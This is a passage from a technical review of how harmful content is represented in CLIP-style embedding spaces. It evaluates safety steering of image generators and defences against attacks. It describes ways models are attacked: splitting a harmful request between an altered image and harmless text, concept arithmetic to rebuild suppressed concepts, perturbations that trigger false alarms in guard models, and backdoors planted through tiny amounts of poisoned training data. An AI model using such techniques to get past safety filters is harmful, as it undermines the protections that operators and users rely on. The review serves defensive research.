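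Deleting the direction that this classifier uses removes only a seventh of each unsafe term's squared length, and each term keeps a cosine of 0.93 with its old position. The seven categories now average to the origin, where the ordinary terms are, so no flat boundary can separate all of them from the ordinary terms. Someone checking with an all-purpose detector would conclude that the edit had worked. A detector for violence alone would still find every violent term, because violent terms score 0.86 on the violence coordinate and all other terms score zero or less.

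Removing all the harm requires deleting all seven directions. Suppose "surgery" is 0.6 times the "shocking" vector plus 0.8 times a medical vector. It scores 0.6, so the classifier wrongly flags it. Deleting the seven directions also removes its "shocking" component, leaving a vector whose cosine similarity to the original is 0.8. In the real embedding space, each category needs many directions, and many more harmless terms have a component along at least one of them.

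Park, Lee and Shim see this pattern when they delete a pooled unsafe subspace from real embeddings. They measure how much each term changes by the cosine between its original and edited embeddings, and by how many of its ten nearest neighbours in the vocabulary it keeps. Unsafe terms change most, then safety-adjacent terms, then ordinary ones. Deleting more dimensions further damages the safety-adjacent terms and eventually the ordinary ones.

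They repeated the analysis with the larger OpenCLIP text encoder used in Stable Diffusion XL, and with T5, a language model trained only on text. The order was the same, but the amount of damage differed between encoders. The T5 result suggests that the entanglement comes from language in general, not from CLIP's contrastive training.

All of this concerns isolated words and short phrases. Full prompts could be easier to separate than single terms because they provide context. "Shooting" is on the violence list, for example, but a prompt about a wedding photographer would normally make clear that the word is harmless. Full prompts could also be harder to separate, since *AEIOU* (2024) shows that a harmful and a benign sentence about similar objects can remain close in CLIP's pooled text space. *AEIOU* also found that different attention heads in the text encoder respond to different kinds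 of harmful content, which again suggests several signals instead of one.

### Steering away from the wrong harm

Even if the embeddings contain no clean "unsafe" direction, a crude one might make an image generator safer. Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Collides*, tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a safeguard called SLD. At each step of generation, SLD compares the model's prediction for the user's prompt with its prediction for a list of harmful keywords, and pushes the image away from the keyword prediction. They varied the keywords and measured how often the output was harmful.

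| Keywords to steer away from | Sexual prompts | Violence prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 52.8% |
| Hate | 72.4% | 34.6% |
| Illegal activity | 64.6% | 18.6% |
| Violence | 59.4% | 6.2% |
| Sexual content | 3.2% | 26.4% |
| Hate and sexual content | 5.8% | 20.4% |
| All categories | 48.8% | 13.6% |

For sexual prompts, only the matching direction works, and merging all the categories loses most of the benefit. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to cancellation, because the categories' directions diverge, sometimes oppose each other, and change as the image forms. Merging also dilutes each category's direction even when none of them oppose each other. In the example with seven perpendicular categories, the merged direction has a cosine of only 0.38 with each of them.

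In the violence column, every mismatched direction cuts harmful output by between a third and two thirds, which supports the shared-direction idea more than the paper's emphasis on conflict would suggest. The categories may have something in common, or any strong change may disrupt a violent scene. A comparison with random directions of the same strength would help distinguish between these explanations.

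One direction may not be enough even for one category. *Conditioned Activation Transport for T2I Safety Steering* (2026) restricted both training and testing to sexual content, which should give a linear method its best chance. On the Infinity generator, one linear method lowered the match between image and prompt from 0.32 to 0.15, and another lowered it to 0.08, which made the images useless. *PromptGuard* (2025), which learns a safety prompt instead of a direction, reports that training on one harm category carries over unevenly to others.

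*Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (2026) provides the main evidence for a single direction. It takes a safety direction from a language model, maps it into several image generators, and finds that attacks succeed less often in all of them. The strongest reductions often came with larger losses of fidelity, most sharply on Z-Image. This result is compatible with Xiang's table, because a direction can lower the average attack success rate over a mixed set of prompts by working on the common kinds of harm.

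### What happens with images

In chat models that accept images, a single direction taken from text partly carries over to images. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) uses the direction along which a model's internal state shifts when it refuses a written request. At most layers, adding this vector while the model processes an image makes it refuse unsafe images more often than safe ones. It also makes the model refuse many safe images, although subtracting the component that all images share improves the separation between safe and unsafe ones.

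Refusal is distinct from harm, however, because a model can decline in the same way for many reasons. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that the directions for harmfulness differ between categories in every language model tested, and differ more in newer models.

Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) test this more directly on CLIP's own image encoder in *From Weights to Concepts*. They split the weights of an OpenCLIP model's attention heads into individual directions, describe each in words, and suppress those whose descriptions sound unsafe. They then search a pool of safe and unsafe items with unsafe queries to see how often the safe counterpart of each query appears in the top ten results. The edit raised that rate from 29.3% to 29.5% for unsafe captions and from 38.9% to 40.4% for unsafe images.

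The paper counts this as an improvement, but it is close to zero. The same technique worked well on the Waterbirds images, where deleting background directions raised worst-group accuracy from 47.9% to 70.6%. So the method can remove a visual attribute when the attribute has its own directions. Unsafe content may not have such directions, or it may pass through the feed-forward layers, which the edit doesn't change.

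Another difficulty is that little of an image embedding depends on safety. In *SafetyPairs*, Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025) used an image editor to remove only the offending feature, such as an insulting gesture, from unsafe photographs, producing 1,510 matched pairs. CLIP's image encoder places the two versions closer together than the most similar safe and unsafe images in an ordinary dataset. A chat model built on that encoder misjudged pairs more often when they were closer together.

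A direction computed from unmatched images, say crime scenes and beaches, will therefore mostly reflect the scenery. Matched pairs avoid this. They would also allow a test that the text study's centring rules out, which is to subtract the two embeddings in each pair and check whether the shift for weapons points the same way as the shift for nudity. Helbling and colleagues trained a separate linear classifier for each category, and these classifiers performed better once the training data included the edited images.

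Safety classifiers can also be sensitive to image style. In *UnsafeBench* (2024), several recognised real unsafe photographs better than AI-generated unsafe images, while one trained only on generated images did better on the generated ones. This resembles the fragmented directions that Sonthalia and colleagues found for ordinary attributes, so even the single concept "violent" may need one direction for photographs and another for drawings.

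Finally, the answer depends on how someone divided harm into categories beforehand. Park, Lee and Shim's lists put "kidnapping" under both violence and illegal activity. *ShieldCLIP* (2026) sorts concepts into 28 harm categories, and some concepts fall in more than one. Finer categories might each be more compact, but a defender would need more of them. Some harm fits no list of terms. *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (2026) reports that images that are harmful only because they combine harmless concepts stay close to the harmless descriptions in CLIP's space.

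## Can an input be moved between the safe and unsafe regions?

Even if harm has no single direction, any detector that compares a cosine similarity with a threshold has a boundary, and simple vector arithmetic can move an embedding across it. Showing that a photograph or sentence actually has the new embedding requires separate evidence.

### Moving a vector

Take an invented example. An embedding of length 1 has a cosine of 0.18 with an unsafe direction $s$, also of length 1, and the detector flags anything that scores 0.25 or more. Adding $a$ times $s$ and rescaling the result to length 1 gives a score of

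$$\frac{0.18+a}{\sqrt{1+0.36\,a+a^2}},$$

which reaches 0.25 at $a\approx 0.074$. The embedding has then turned by about 4.1 degrees, from 79.6 degrees away from $s$ to 75.5, and its cosine with its old position is 0.997.

This works for almost any starting vector and any direction, including a random one, so it isn't evidence of how CLIP represents harm. The angle of the turn is small, but at CLIP's lowest temperature, raising a caption's cosine similarity by 0.07 multiplies its odds relative to an unaffected caption by about 1,100.

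The example also uses the detector's own direction, which is the shortest way to the boundary. A direction estimated from other images would be less efficient. Suppose its cosine with $s$ is 0.25, the value CLIP reached between dirty kitchens and other dirty rooms, and the rest of it is orthogonal to both $s$ and the embedding. Reaching the threshold now requires adding 0.36 of this direction, which turns the embedding by 19 degrees, and most of that change is unrelated to harm. If the threshold were 0.31, no amount of this direction would be enough.

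### Finding an input that lands there

Some systems accept an embedding directly, so the shifted vector can itself be the input. *The CLIP Model is Secretly an Image-to-Prompt Converter* (2023) turns an image embedding into a prompt embedding for Stable Diffusion, which then generates a picture without a written prompt. The remaining uncertainty is how the system handles an unusual vector. According to *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* (2024), real image and text embeddings lie in thin, unevenly stretched shells, so a large shift can move a vector outside the region covered by the generator's training data.

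*The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space* (2026) estimates how typical a shifted vector is by fitting a probability density to the directions of CLIP embeddings. A common shortcut is to whiten the embedding and measure its length, but *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026) shows that the contrastive objective doesn't determine that length. Even a typical vector might not be the embedding of any real input.

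A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, which CLIP reduces to an embedding of 512 or 768 numbers. Many different images can therefore have nearly the same embedding, and *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025) points out that these include both interpretable pictures and noise-like patterns.

Researchers who study what CLIP has learned often search for an image that matches a given caption, as in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024). In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025), this search mainly produced noise with ordinary CLIP models, but produced recognisable features of the caption with models trained to resist small perturbations. The images were more realistic when the target was an image embedding instead of a caption, perhaps because of the modality gap.

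It is usually possible to find pixel values that produce the required score, but the picture may not show anything. Noise that scores as violent is a false alarm, since no person would see violence in it. Anyone who claims to have moved an image into the unsafe region should describe what the image looks like afterwards.

Text is harder to move because words change in discrete steps. Nobody can choose to rotate a caption's embedding by exactly 4.1 degrees, and there may be no caption whose embedding lies at the target. It is easy to find a caption beyond the threshold ("a violent scene" is probably one), but much harder to find one that also keeps the original caption's meaning.

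*Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) tested an easier task, recovering a caption from its own embedding, where a solution certainly exists. For ViT-L/14, the reconstructions contained 34.4% of the original words in any order, and 46.4% with a text encoder trained for robustness. Some of these failures may not matter, because a different caption can have almost the same embedding. But the results show that the search is hard even when the target is the embedding of a real sentence.

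### When harmless parts add up

An input can also cross into the unsafe region by combining elements that would each score below the threshold alone. In a second invented example, a knife adds 0.10 to a picture's unsafe score, a person adds 0.08, and red stains add 0.12. Any two of these add up to at most 0.22, which is below the threshold of 0.25, but all three add up to 0.30.

These numbers are contributions to the score of the finished embedding. If they were the scores of three separate pictures with perpendicular embeddings, adding the embeddings and rescaling would give a score of $0.30/\sqrt{3}\approx 0.17$, which would still count as safe. One therefore can't predict a combination's score by adding the separate scores of its parts.

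A plain sum also ignores how the parts relate to each other. A fuller description of the score adds an interaction term for each pair of parts:

$$\text{score}=c+\sum_i e_i+\sum_{i<j}e_{ij}.$$

Suppose the scene is a kitchen and the stains are tomato sauce, so the interactions add up to −0.09. The true score is then 0.21, and the additive score of 0.30 causes a false alarm. In another picture, there are no stains, but someone points the knife at the person. The additive score of 0.18 misses this threat because it leaves out an interaction of +0.10, which brings the true score to 0.28.

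Embedding the whole picture solves this problem only if CLIP's own score reflects the interaction. It often doesn't when two objects swap attributes, and the detector is then wrong even without the additive shortcut.

In *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) fitted this kind of formula to real CLIP scores by masking image patches and words and recording how the score changed. In one test, they put four pictures into a collage and checked whether an explanation linked each word of the prompt to its own picture. Chance was 0.25. Explanations with a single number per patch or word scored 0.28 to 0.37, and the versions of their method with interactions scored 0.81 to 0.86.

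The test favours interactions, because a single number for a patch doesn't show which of four words it matches. A full account would also have to cover 25,425 possible pairs for 196 patches and 30 words, and the method would still leave out effects that need three parts at once, like the overdose scene described below.

*Grad-ECLIP* (2025) compared the score of a phrase, such as "small cube", with the score of the added word alone. The word's score explained 61% of the variation in the phrase's score when the word fitted the image, but only 11% when it didn't. Phrases with a wrong word scored about as high as the base word alone. An additive prediction would therefore be least reliable for partly wrong descriptions.

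Existing moderation services also often miss harm that arises only from a combination of images. In *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together*, Lv, Cui and colleagues (2026) collected sets of pictures that are harmless individually but harmful together. In their opening example, pictures of scattered pills, an empty medicine bottle and a man lying down suggest an overdose when seen together. They joined each set into one image and sent it to four commercial services, which caught between 10% and 30% of the harmful sets.

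Some of that failure comes from the collage format. GPT-5.4 caught 75.6% of the harmful sets when it received the pictures separately and 58.5% when they were joined in a collage. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 94.1%, but also flagged about a third of the safe sets. A smaller model that Lv and colleagues trained for the task caught 92.0% and cleared 90.2% of the safe sets. It may partly have learned to recognise generated images, because an image generator made most of the harmful pictures, while the researchers collected the safe ones. None of these tests measured CLIP directly.

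### Moving prompts towards safety

*Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, from June 2026, tests whether one shift can make many different prompts safer, and whether the shift still works in another model. It uses 1,000 pairs of safe and unsafe prompts from the dataset that accompanies *Conditioned Activation Transport for T2I Safety Steering*. The two prompts in a pair are meant to describe the same scene except for the harm, for example a man lying still on a pavement at night and a bloodied corpse in the same place. Some pairs match less closely, such as one that contrasts a tourist posing in a replica pillory with a mob stoning a bleeding medieval peasant.

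For each pair, they ran both prompts through a language model and averaged its final hidden states over the tokens. They then subtracted the unsafe average from the safe one to cancel out the scenery the two prompts share. The safety direction is the mean of all 1,000 differences.

This vector can't be used directly in another model, because the coordinates are different. To translate it, the researchers collected 27,000 harmless texts, processed most of them with both the language model and the image generator's text encoder, and fitted a map from one set of states to the other. They tried a rotation, a general linear map and a small neural network. They then rescaled the translated vector to suit the new model and added a multiple of it to every token state. The fitting used no unsafe examples from the target model.

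They measured harm on 4,703 prompts from I2P, a benchmark of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, and counted an output as harmful if either of two automatic detectors flagged it. They measured the damage on images generated from 5,000 harmless captions, using CLIP similarity and FID. CLIP similarity measures how well the images fit their captions. FID measures the distance between the generated images and a set of real ones, so lower is better. The table shows two of the four image generators, with Llama 3.1 8B as the source of the transferred directions.

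| | Flux1-Schnell: harmful | CLIP similarity | FID | Z-Image-Turbo: harmful | CLIP similarity | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 30.7% | 0.319 | 29.2 | 30.4% | 0.319 | 31.7 |
| Random direction | 28.1% | 0.313 | 31.8 | 17.1% | 0.274 | 45.8 |
| Direction from the generator's own encoder | 8.5% | 0.306 | 35.3 | 9.1% | 0.288 | 42.1 |
| Transferred by linear map | 11.0% | 0.306 | 35.5 | 10.5% | 0.287 | 42.2 |
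| Transferred by rotation | 3.8% | 0.308 | 34.4 | 0.2% | 0.249 | 73.5 |

On Flux1-Schnell, a random direction does almost nothing, so the choice of direction clearly matters. The rotated direction beats the one computed in the generator's own encoder on all three measures, though this result depends on the source model. With Mistral 7B as the source, harmful outputs fell to 3.3%, but FID rose to 48.7.

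On Z-Image-Turbo, a random direction nearly halved the harmful outputs, so some of the apparent safety comes from damaging the images. The rotation is the most extreme case: its harmful output rate is 0.2%, but its FID is more than twice the original. The linear map is better evidence that the models share something, because its results are close to those of the generator's own direction on every measure.

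The researchers gave the vectors from all three maps the same length, so length doesn't explain why the rotation is stronger. Perhaps the linear map shrinks components that the harmless texts don't predict well, while the rotation keeps them and pushes the states further from their normal range.

A direction made from the harm categories' names worked less reliably than one made from matched pairs. It lowered harmful outputs to 14.9% on Flux1-Schnell but raised them from 38.4% to 40.7% on Qwen-Image. Separate directions for each category did better than the single average direction at similar CLIP similarity, but the researchers chose among them using the benchmark's own labels, and a deployed system would have to predict the category.

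The researchers did all of this steering in text encoders other than CLIP's. Flux1-Schnell has a CLIP encoder, but they steered only its second encoder, T5. The study is therefore evidence for reusable safety shifts in text representations generally, but CLIP's embeddings would need to be tested separately.

*Conditioned Activation Transport*, the source of the prompt pairs, is more pessimistic about linear shifts. It argues that no single linear direction can solve the problem, and illustrates this with four clusters of points in a plane. Two must move inwards and two outwards, so the average shift suits none of them. On the full range of harms, as on sexual content alone, some linear methods ruined the images. One cut harmful outputs to zero, but CLIP similarity fell to 0.07.

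But the simplest linear method, adding the average difference between safe and unsafe prompts, did quite well in the same experiments:

| | Z-Image: harmful | CLIP similarity | Infinity: harmful | CLIP similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 33.9% | 0.35 | 31.7% | 0.33 |
| Average shift | 9.6% | 0.34 | 12.2% | 0.32 |
| The paper's non-linear method | 7.0% | 0.33 | 4.8% | 0.32 |

The test set had 230 unsafe prompts, so the two methods differ by six prompts on Z-Image and 17 on Infinity. A single average shift produced most of the improvement, but it sometimes left the harmful element in place, such as a swastika in a tattoo. CLIP similarity is also a coarse measure.

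### What linear structure adds

Linear structure means that a shift measured on one scene can be reused on others. If embeddings were exactly additive, turning a calm scene into a violent one would change the score by the same amount for every scene, apart from the effect of rescaling. If that change were measured once as 0.07, any scene scoring 0.18 or more would be known to reach a threshold of 0.25 after the shift. If only the direction were fixed, and the amount varied from half to one and a half times the usual, the change would be between 0.035 and 0.105, so one could predict that the score would rise but often not whether it would reach the threshold.

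Real CLIP embeddings are less regular than either case, since a direction found in one kind of image can be weak in another. The steering results are consistent with this. An average shift makes most prompts safer, and can do so in a model it didn't come from, but we can't use it to predict what will happen to a particular prompt.

Crossing a boundary once needs no such structure. Suppose every one of the 150,528 numbers in an image changes by one brightness step out of 255, which is too little to see. Suppose also that moving a single number across its whole range would change the unsafe score by only 0.00012. If every change pushes the score the same way, the total is

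$$150{,}528\times\frac{1}{255}\times 0.00012\approx 0.07,$$

which is enough to take the first example from 0.18 to 0.25. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel and typically move the score by about 0.0002. This explains how an image can withstand ordinary noise and still be vulnerable to small changes chosen for it. *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (2026) describes such perturbations as a general feature of neural networks, with no mention of concept directions.

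The calculation assumes only that the score responds roughly in proportion to very small changes in the pixels of one image. It does not require the embeddings of combinations such as red cars and blue houses to form a parallelogram. Images could be just as easy to push across a boundary if the encoder had no consistent concept directions, although the required change might differ for every image.

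## How can attackers exploit the embedding space, and can tampering be detected?

What an attacker can gain by moving an embedding depends on what they control. A user of an image generator controls the prompt. Someone who uploads pictures to a chat model, or posts them where other people will reuse them, controls the images. Someone whose pictures and captions end up in a training set can change the model itself, usually by planting a backdoor. A backdoored model behaves normally unless an image contains a particular mark, called the trigger, in which case it treats the image as an example of whatever the attacker chose.

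Some attackers want a filter to miss harmful content. Others want to cause false alarms, so that a service turns away its ordinary users, or a wrong match, such as a picture with a high CLIP score for a caption it doesn't fit, which could move it up in search results. A defence against one of these attacks can make another easier. For example, lowering a filter's threshold catches more harmful content but makes false alarms easier to cause.

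### Which attacks need linear structure?

*Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (Yeon, Ha and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 attack that splits a harmful request between an altered image and a harmless sentence. The attack depends on the encoder's sensitivity, because the altered image's embedding only has to be close to a chosen one. The chat model then combines the image with the sentence, so the attack doesn't require attribute vectors to add up in CLIP's space.

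In *Concept Arithmetics for Circumventing Concept Inhibition in Diffusion Models* (2024), Petsiuk and Saenko combined concepts that an image generator still permitted to rebuild one it had been trained to suppress. The attack depends on linear composition, mainly in how the generator responds to prompts rather than in CLIP's joint space. Making the generator robust to small changes around the suppressed concept doesn't stop the attack, because the permitted concepts can lie far from the suppressed one.

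In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) attacked guard models, which screen requests before a chat model answers them. They slightly altered harmless photographs, and the guard models flagged 76–86% of the altered photographs as unsafe. This attack again exploits the models' sensitivity to small changes in the input, and it doesn't require a single "unsafe" direction in the embedding space.

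### One encoder in many products

Anyone can download the most popular CLIP-style encoders, and developers often build on them without retraining them. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) points out that a backdoor in such a frozen encoder carries over into the search systems, classifiers and chat models built on it. Attackers can plant a backdoor through the original training data, but *The Platonic Defense* (2026) also lists attacks that change an encoder's weights directly, so a copy from an unofficial source may be unsafe even if the original was clean. An attacker can also study a public encoder privately, without sending any suspicious requests to the target product.

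Shi and colleagues found that their altered photographs fooled other guard models at most 3.7% of the time, which they attribute to those models' different image encoders. If they are right, using different encoders for the filter and the chat model would give some protection against this kind of attack.

### Finding poisoned training pairs

An attacker can plant a backdoor in CLIP by poisoning very little of its training data. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) reports that an attack can succeed almost every time with 0.01% of the data poisoned, whereas attacks on ordinary supervised models generally need 1–10%. In a dataset of three million image–caption pairs, 0.01% is 300 pairs.

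Huang and colleagues found that these few pairs are easy to spot, because their embeddings have unusually sparse neighbourhoods. If $d_k(q)$ is the distance from an embedding $q$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, one of their scores is

$$\text{SLOF}_k(q)=\frac1k\sum_{o\in NN_k(q)}\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)},$$

where the sum runs over the $k$ nearest neighbours of $q$. An image with $d_k=0.6$ whose neighbours all have $d_k=0.3$ scores 2. An image in an evenly populated area scores about 1.

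With scores like this, four GPUs can clean CC3M, a dataset of about three million captioned web images, within 15 minutes. The scan also found an unintentional backdoor in the original CC3M, which a popular OpenCLIP model had learned.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, show that checking whether each caption fits its image is a poor way to detect poisoned pairs, because their scores overlap with those of clean pairs. Their method predicts a text embedding from each image and compares that embedding's score with the real caption's. The pairs with the largest differences form a reference set. A second stage checks whether the remaining doubtful captions resemble that set, since poisoned captions describe the same target and so cluster together.

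In tests of nine attacks with 0.5% of CC3M poisoned, the method had to flag an average of 5.79% of the clean pairs to catch every poisoned one. For three million pairs, that means discarding about 173,000 clean pairs to remove 15,000 poisoned ones. This loss is acceptable for a training set, but the same false-alarm rate would be a nuisance in a filter for user uploads.

Nobody can tell which threshold catches every poisoned pair without knowing which pairs are poisoned, so the second stage comes with a statistical guarantee that limits the chance of missing one. The guarantee assumes that the reference set is typical of the poisoned pairs, which may not be true because the method fills that set with the pairs that have the largest mismatches. Chen and colleagues tested the defence against attackers who knew about it and report that it remained effective.

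### Removing the trigger from a picture

Many developers can't inspect the training data, so Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy look for the trigger in each incoming image. Their defence, CLIPGuard, requires only the encoder's outputs. It covers small parts of the image one at a time and measures how far the embedding moves, because a trigger should have far more influence than its size would suggest. CLIPGuard then outlines objects in the most influential areas, paints over each candidate, and checks how much the embedding changes and how far the image's match with its best-fitting captions drops. If a combined score exceeds a threshold, CLIPGuard replaces the original image with the painted-over version.

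The experiments tested the defence on CLIP's ViT-B/16 model with planted triggers, using images from STL-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and from a ten-category subset of ImageNet. The seven attacks included visible patches, overlays, printed objects and misleading writing. The table gives averages over four older and three newer attacks.

| | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended | Clean accuracy, undefended | Clean accuracy, defended |
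|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10, older attacks | 98.4% | 3.2% | 90.0% | 84.0% |
| STL-10, newer attacks | 96.6% | 3.5% | 88.9% | 83.4% |
| ImageNet subset, older attacks | 98.1% | 4.2% | 58.3% | 54.7% |
| ImageNet subset, newer attacks | 97.4% | 3.2% | 58.1% | 55.0% |

The paper doesn't report detection or false-alarm rates, but the drop in accuracy on clean images gives a lower bound on false alarms. With the older attacks, clean accuracy on STL-10 fell by six points, so the defence must have altered at least 6% of the clean images. These false alarms aren't surprising, because painting over a small bird in a large sky also moves the embedding and lowers the match with "bird".

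The low attack success rates are impressive, especially for overlays that cover the whole picture, where it isn't obvious why repainting a few regions should help. But the attackers poisoned 10% of the training images in the main tests and never less than 5%, 500 times the 0.01% that can be enough for an attack. A trigger planted with fewer examples might leave a weaker signal. One of the thresholds depends on the dataset, so someone has to set it for each new use. None of the tests involved an attacker who knew about the defence.

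### Checking how image and text combine

When an attacker splits a harmful request between an image and a sentence, inspecting either part alone may not reveal the harm. Yeon and colleagues' defence, FlowGuard, runs the chat model on the text alone, on the image with a neutral prompt, and on both inputs together. Each run gives a probability distribution over the first token of the answer.

FlowGuard computes four numbers from these distributions. Two measure how far the combined prediction departs from the text-only and image-only predictions, and a third measures how well those two agree. The fourth, called synergy, measures whether combining the inputs makes the model more certain:

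$$S=\frac{H(P_{text})+H(P_{image})}{2}-H(P_{both}).$$

Here $H$ is the entropy, which is high when many tokens are plausible. If the entropies are 3 bits for the text, 2 for the image and 1.5 for both, then $S=1$, and the model is more certain with both inputs than it is on average with one. If the entropy for both is 2.8 bits instead, then $S=-0.3$, and combining the inputs has made the model less certain than that average.

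An anomaly detector learns the normal range of these numbers from 10,000 harmless questions about images, without seeing any attacks. Yeon and colleagues tested it on nine kinds of attack and on direct harmful requests, using three safety benchmarks. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open chat model, the split image–text attack succeeded 84–89% of the time without a defence and 8–9% with FlowGuard. The detector is less effective against text-only attacks, which still succeed up to 14% of the time.

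The same kind of anomaly detector does much worse on the chat model's final hidden states, where the split attack still succeeds in 42–44% of cases. These attacks seem to stand out more by how the three predictions relate to each other than by their position in the embedding space, which is how poisoned training images stand out in CLIP.

FlowGuard flags 2.4% of harmless inputs at its default threshold, and the rate may be higher for unusual pictures. On a benchmark of low-quality photographs, the chat model's accuracy fell from 56.2% to 53.8% with FlowGuard on. If blocked answers caused the whole drop, FlowGuard blocked about 4% of the answers that would have been correct.

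Unlike Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, Yeon and colleagues tested attackers who knew how the defence worked. They measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a random attack looks more anomalous than a random harmless input. The AUROC was 0.94 for ordinary attacks. An attacker with full access who tried to look normal could weaken the detector considerably, but the AUROC stayed at 0.78 or above until the attack itself stopped working. A second attacker made the image and text point to the same opening for the answer, and FlowGuard cut that attack's success rate from 86.4% to 11.2%.

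FlowGuard needs the model's token probabilities and takes about 1.3 seconds per input. It monitors a chat model's predictions, so it can't protect an image search or a filter that uses CLIP's embeddings directly.

### Images that lose their score in grey

A much simpler check targets images that someone has altered to raise their CLIP score. In *FoCLIP*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) noticed that such images lose most of their advantage when converted to greyscale. Their scores fell by 63.2% on average, compared with 8.5% for the original images. For $N$ captions $c_i$, with $s(x,c_i)$ as the cosine similarity between image $x$ and caption $c_i$, the check computes

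$$D(x)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|s(x,c_i)-s(\text{grey}(x),c_i)\big|.$$

It flags an image if its original score is high and $D$ is large both in absolute terms and relative to that score.

The test used 25 ImageNet categories with 50 images each, and compared every altered image with its original. The main result is 91%, which the paper calls accuracy in one place and precision in another. It doesn't report a separate false-alarm rate. The researchers tuned the thresholds on the test images, so the result on new images could be worse.

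Half the test images were altered, far more than a real service would receive. If one upload in a hundred is altered, and the check catches 91% of altered images and wrongly flags 9% of the others, more than nine in ten flags will be false alarms. Unaltered pictures whose captions depend on colour, such as "a red car", could be especially likely to be flagged.

Chen and colleagues argue that evading the check would be difficult, because an attacker would need a high score that hardly changes when the image is converted to greyscale. But they didn't test such an attack, and they acknowledge that the check may not work for every way of altering images.

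Simple image processing doesn't remove every alteration. In Shi and colleagues' tests, JPEG compression reduced the success of their false-alarm attack from 78.4% to 71.2%, and smoothing reduced it to 61.4%. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) instead plants a backdoor that the defender controls. An attacker's small changes to an image trigger the backdoor, and the model's response helps the defender detect and correct the image. The paper reports robust results on 16 benchmarks.

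### Could an audit find weaknesses before release?

Some weaknesses come from cues that a model learned by accident, and an audit can look for these before anyone attacks. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, used a sparse autoencoder to split CLIP's image representation into learned components, and then measured how much each one contributes to a caption's score. If $a_j$ is a component's activation and $y$ is the cosine similarity between image and caption, its contribution is approximately

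$$R_j\approx a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}.$$

They flagged components that contributed much more than usual to a high score for the wrong category, and then inspected them by hand.

This revealed more than 220 failures of four kinds. They came from ambiguous words, such as "crane" for a bird or a machine; compound nouns, such as "Egyptian cat"; writing in the image; and visual cues that often accompany a category without defining it. Compared with captions, linear classifiers trained on image embeddings handled ambiguity and writing better but relied more on such visual cues.

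Dreyer and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognise melanoma from the embeddings of a CLIP model for skin images, and found that it treated a red tint as a sign that a lesion was *not* melanoma. Adding red to the test images lowered accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9%. The roughly linear structure of the embeddings helped them reduce this effect. They estimated a direction for the red tint and added random amounts of it to the embeddings while retraining the classifier. Adding red to the test images then lowered accuracy on melanomas by only about 5 points, instead of about 21.

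An audit like this could have alerted developers to writing in images, which attackers already exploit. In Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's tests, attacks using misleading writing succeeded about 95% of the time without a defence. But the audit can only find cues that occur in the images it examines, so it would probably miss a planted trigger that appears in none of them. It also doesn't search for tiny changes chosen by an attacker. Papadimitriou and colleagues found that the rarer components are unreliable, and the labels come from another CLIP-style model, which may have some of the same weaknesses.

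*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) looks for planted triggers more directly, by trying to reconstruct one from the model itself. It applies to CLIP models adapted to a task by training the prompts. In tests on one kind of backdoor across ten datasets, the reconstructed trigger worked on an average of 95% of images when the search used 1,000 unrelated images, but on only 60% when it used 100. On one dataset, using the smaller set lowered the rate from 84% to 1%, so an audit with too few images could miss a backdoor.

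## Can unsafe content be removed by editing embeddings at run time?

A service that detects an unsafe request can refuse it or edit the vectors inside the model as it runs. With editing, a request for a bloody street scene might produce the street without the blood. Editing methods differ mainly in the rule they use to identify which part of a vector represents the unsafe content.

### Deleting a direction

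The simplest rule is orthogonal projection. Given a vector $z$ and an unsafe direction $q$ of length 1, it computes

$$z'=z-(q\cdot z)\,q.$$

The inner product $q\cdot z$ measures how far $z$ extends along $q$, and subtracting that much of $q$ leaves a vector at right angles to it. To delete several directions at once, one collects them as the columns of a matrix $C$ and computes

$$z'=(I-P_C)\,z,\qquad P_C=C(C^\top C)^{-1}C^\top.$$

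Without the inverse in the middle, the formula would subtract the shared part of overlapping columns more than once.

Imagine a space with three coordinates, one for a boxing ring, one for a street and one for people hitting each other. Deleting the third coordinate has these effects:

| Prompt | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| a mugging | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0.6, 0) |
| a peaceful street | (0, 0.8, −0.6) | (0, 0.8, 0) |
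| a boxing match | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | (0.8, 0, 0) |

Projection removes everything that lies along $q$, including harmless meanings and the opposite of harm. The mugging prompt loses its violence, as intended, but the peaceful street prompt loses its peacefulness, and the two embeddings now differ only in length. The boxing match prompt keeps the ring but loses the fighting.

### Two early safeguards

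Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, introduced SLD, the safeguard that Xiang and colleagues tested with different keywords. It edits the developing image instead of the prompt. A diffusion model, the usual kind of image generator, starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step. It predicts the noise once with the user's prompt ($\epsilon_p$) and once with an empty prompt ($\epsilon_0$), then exaggerates the difference to make the image fit the prompt. SLD adds a third prediction, $\epsilon_S$, for a list of twenty unwanted things that runs from "hate" to "cruelty":

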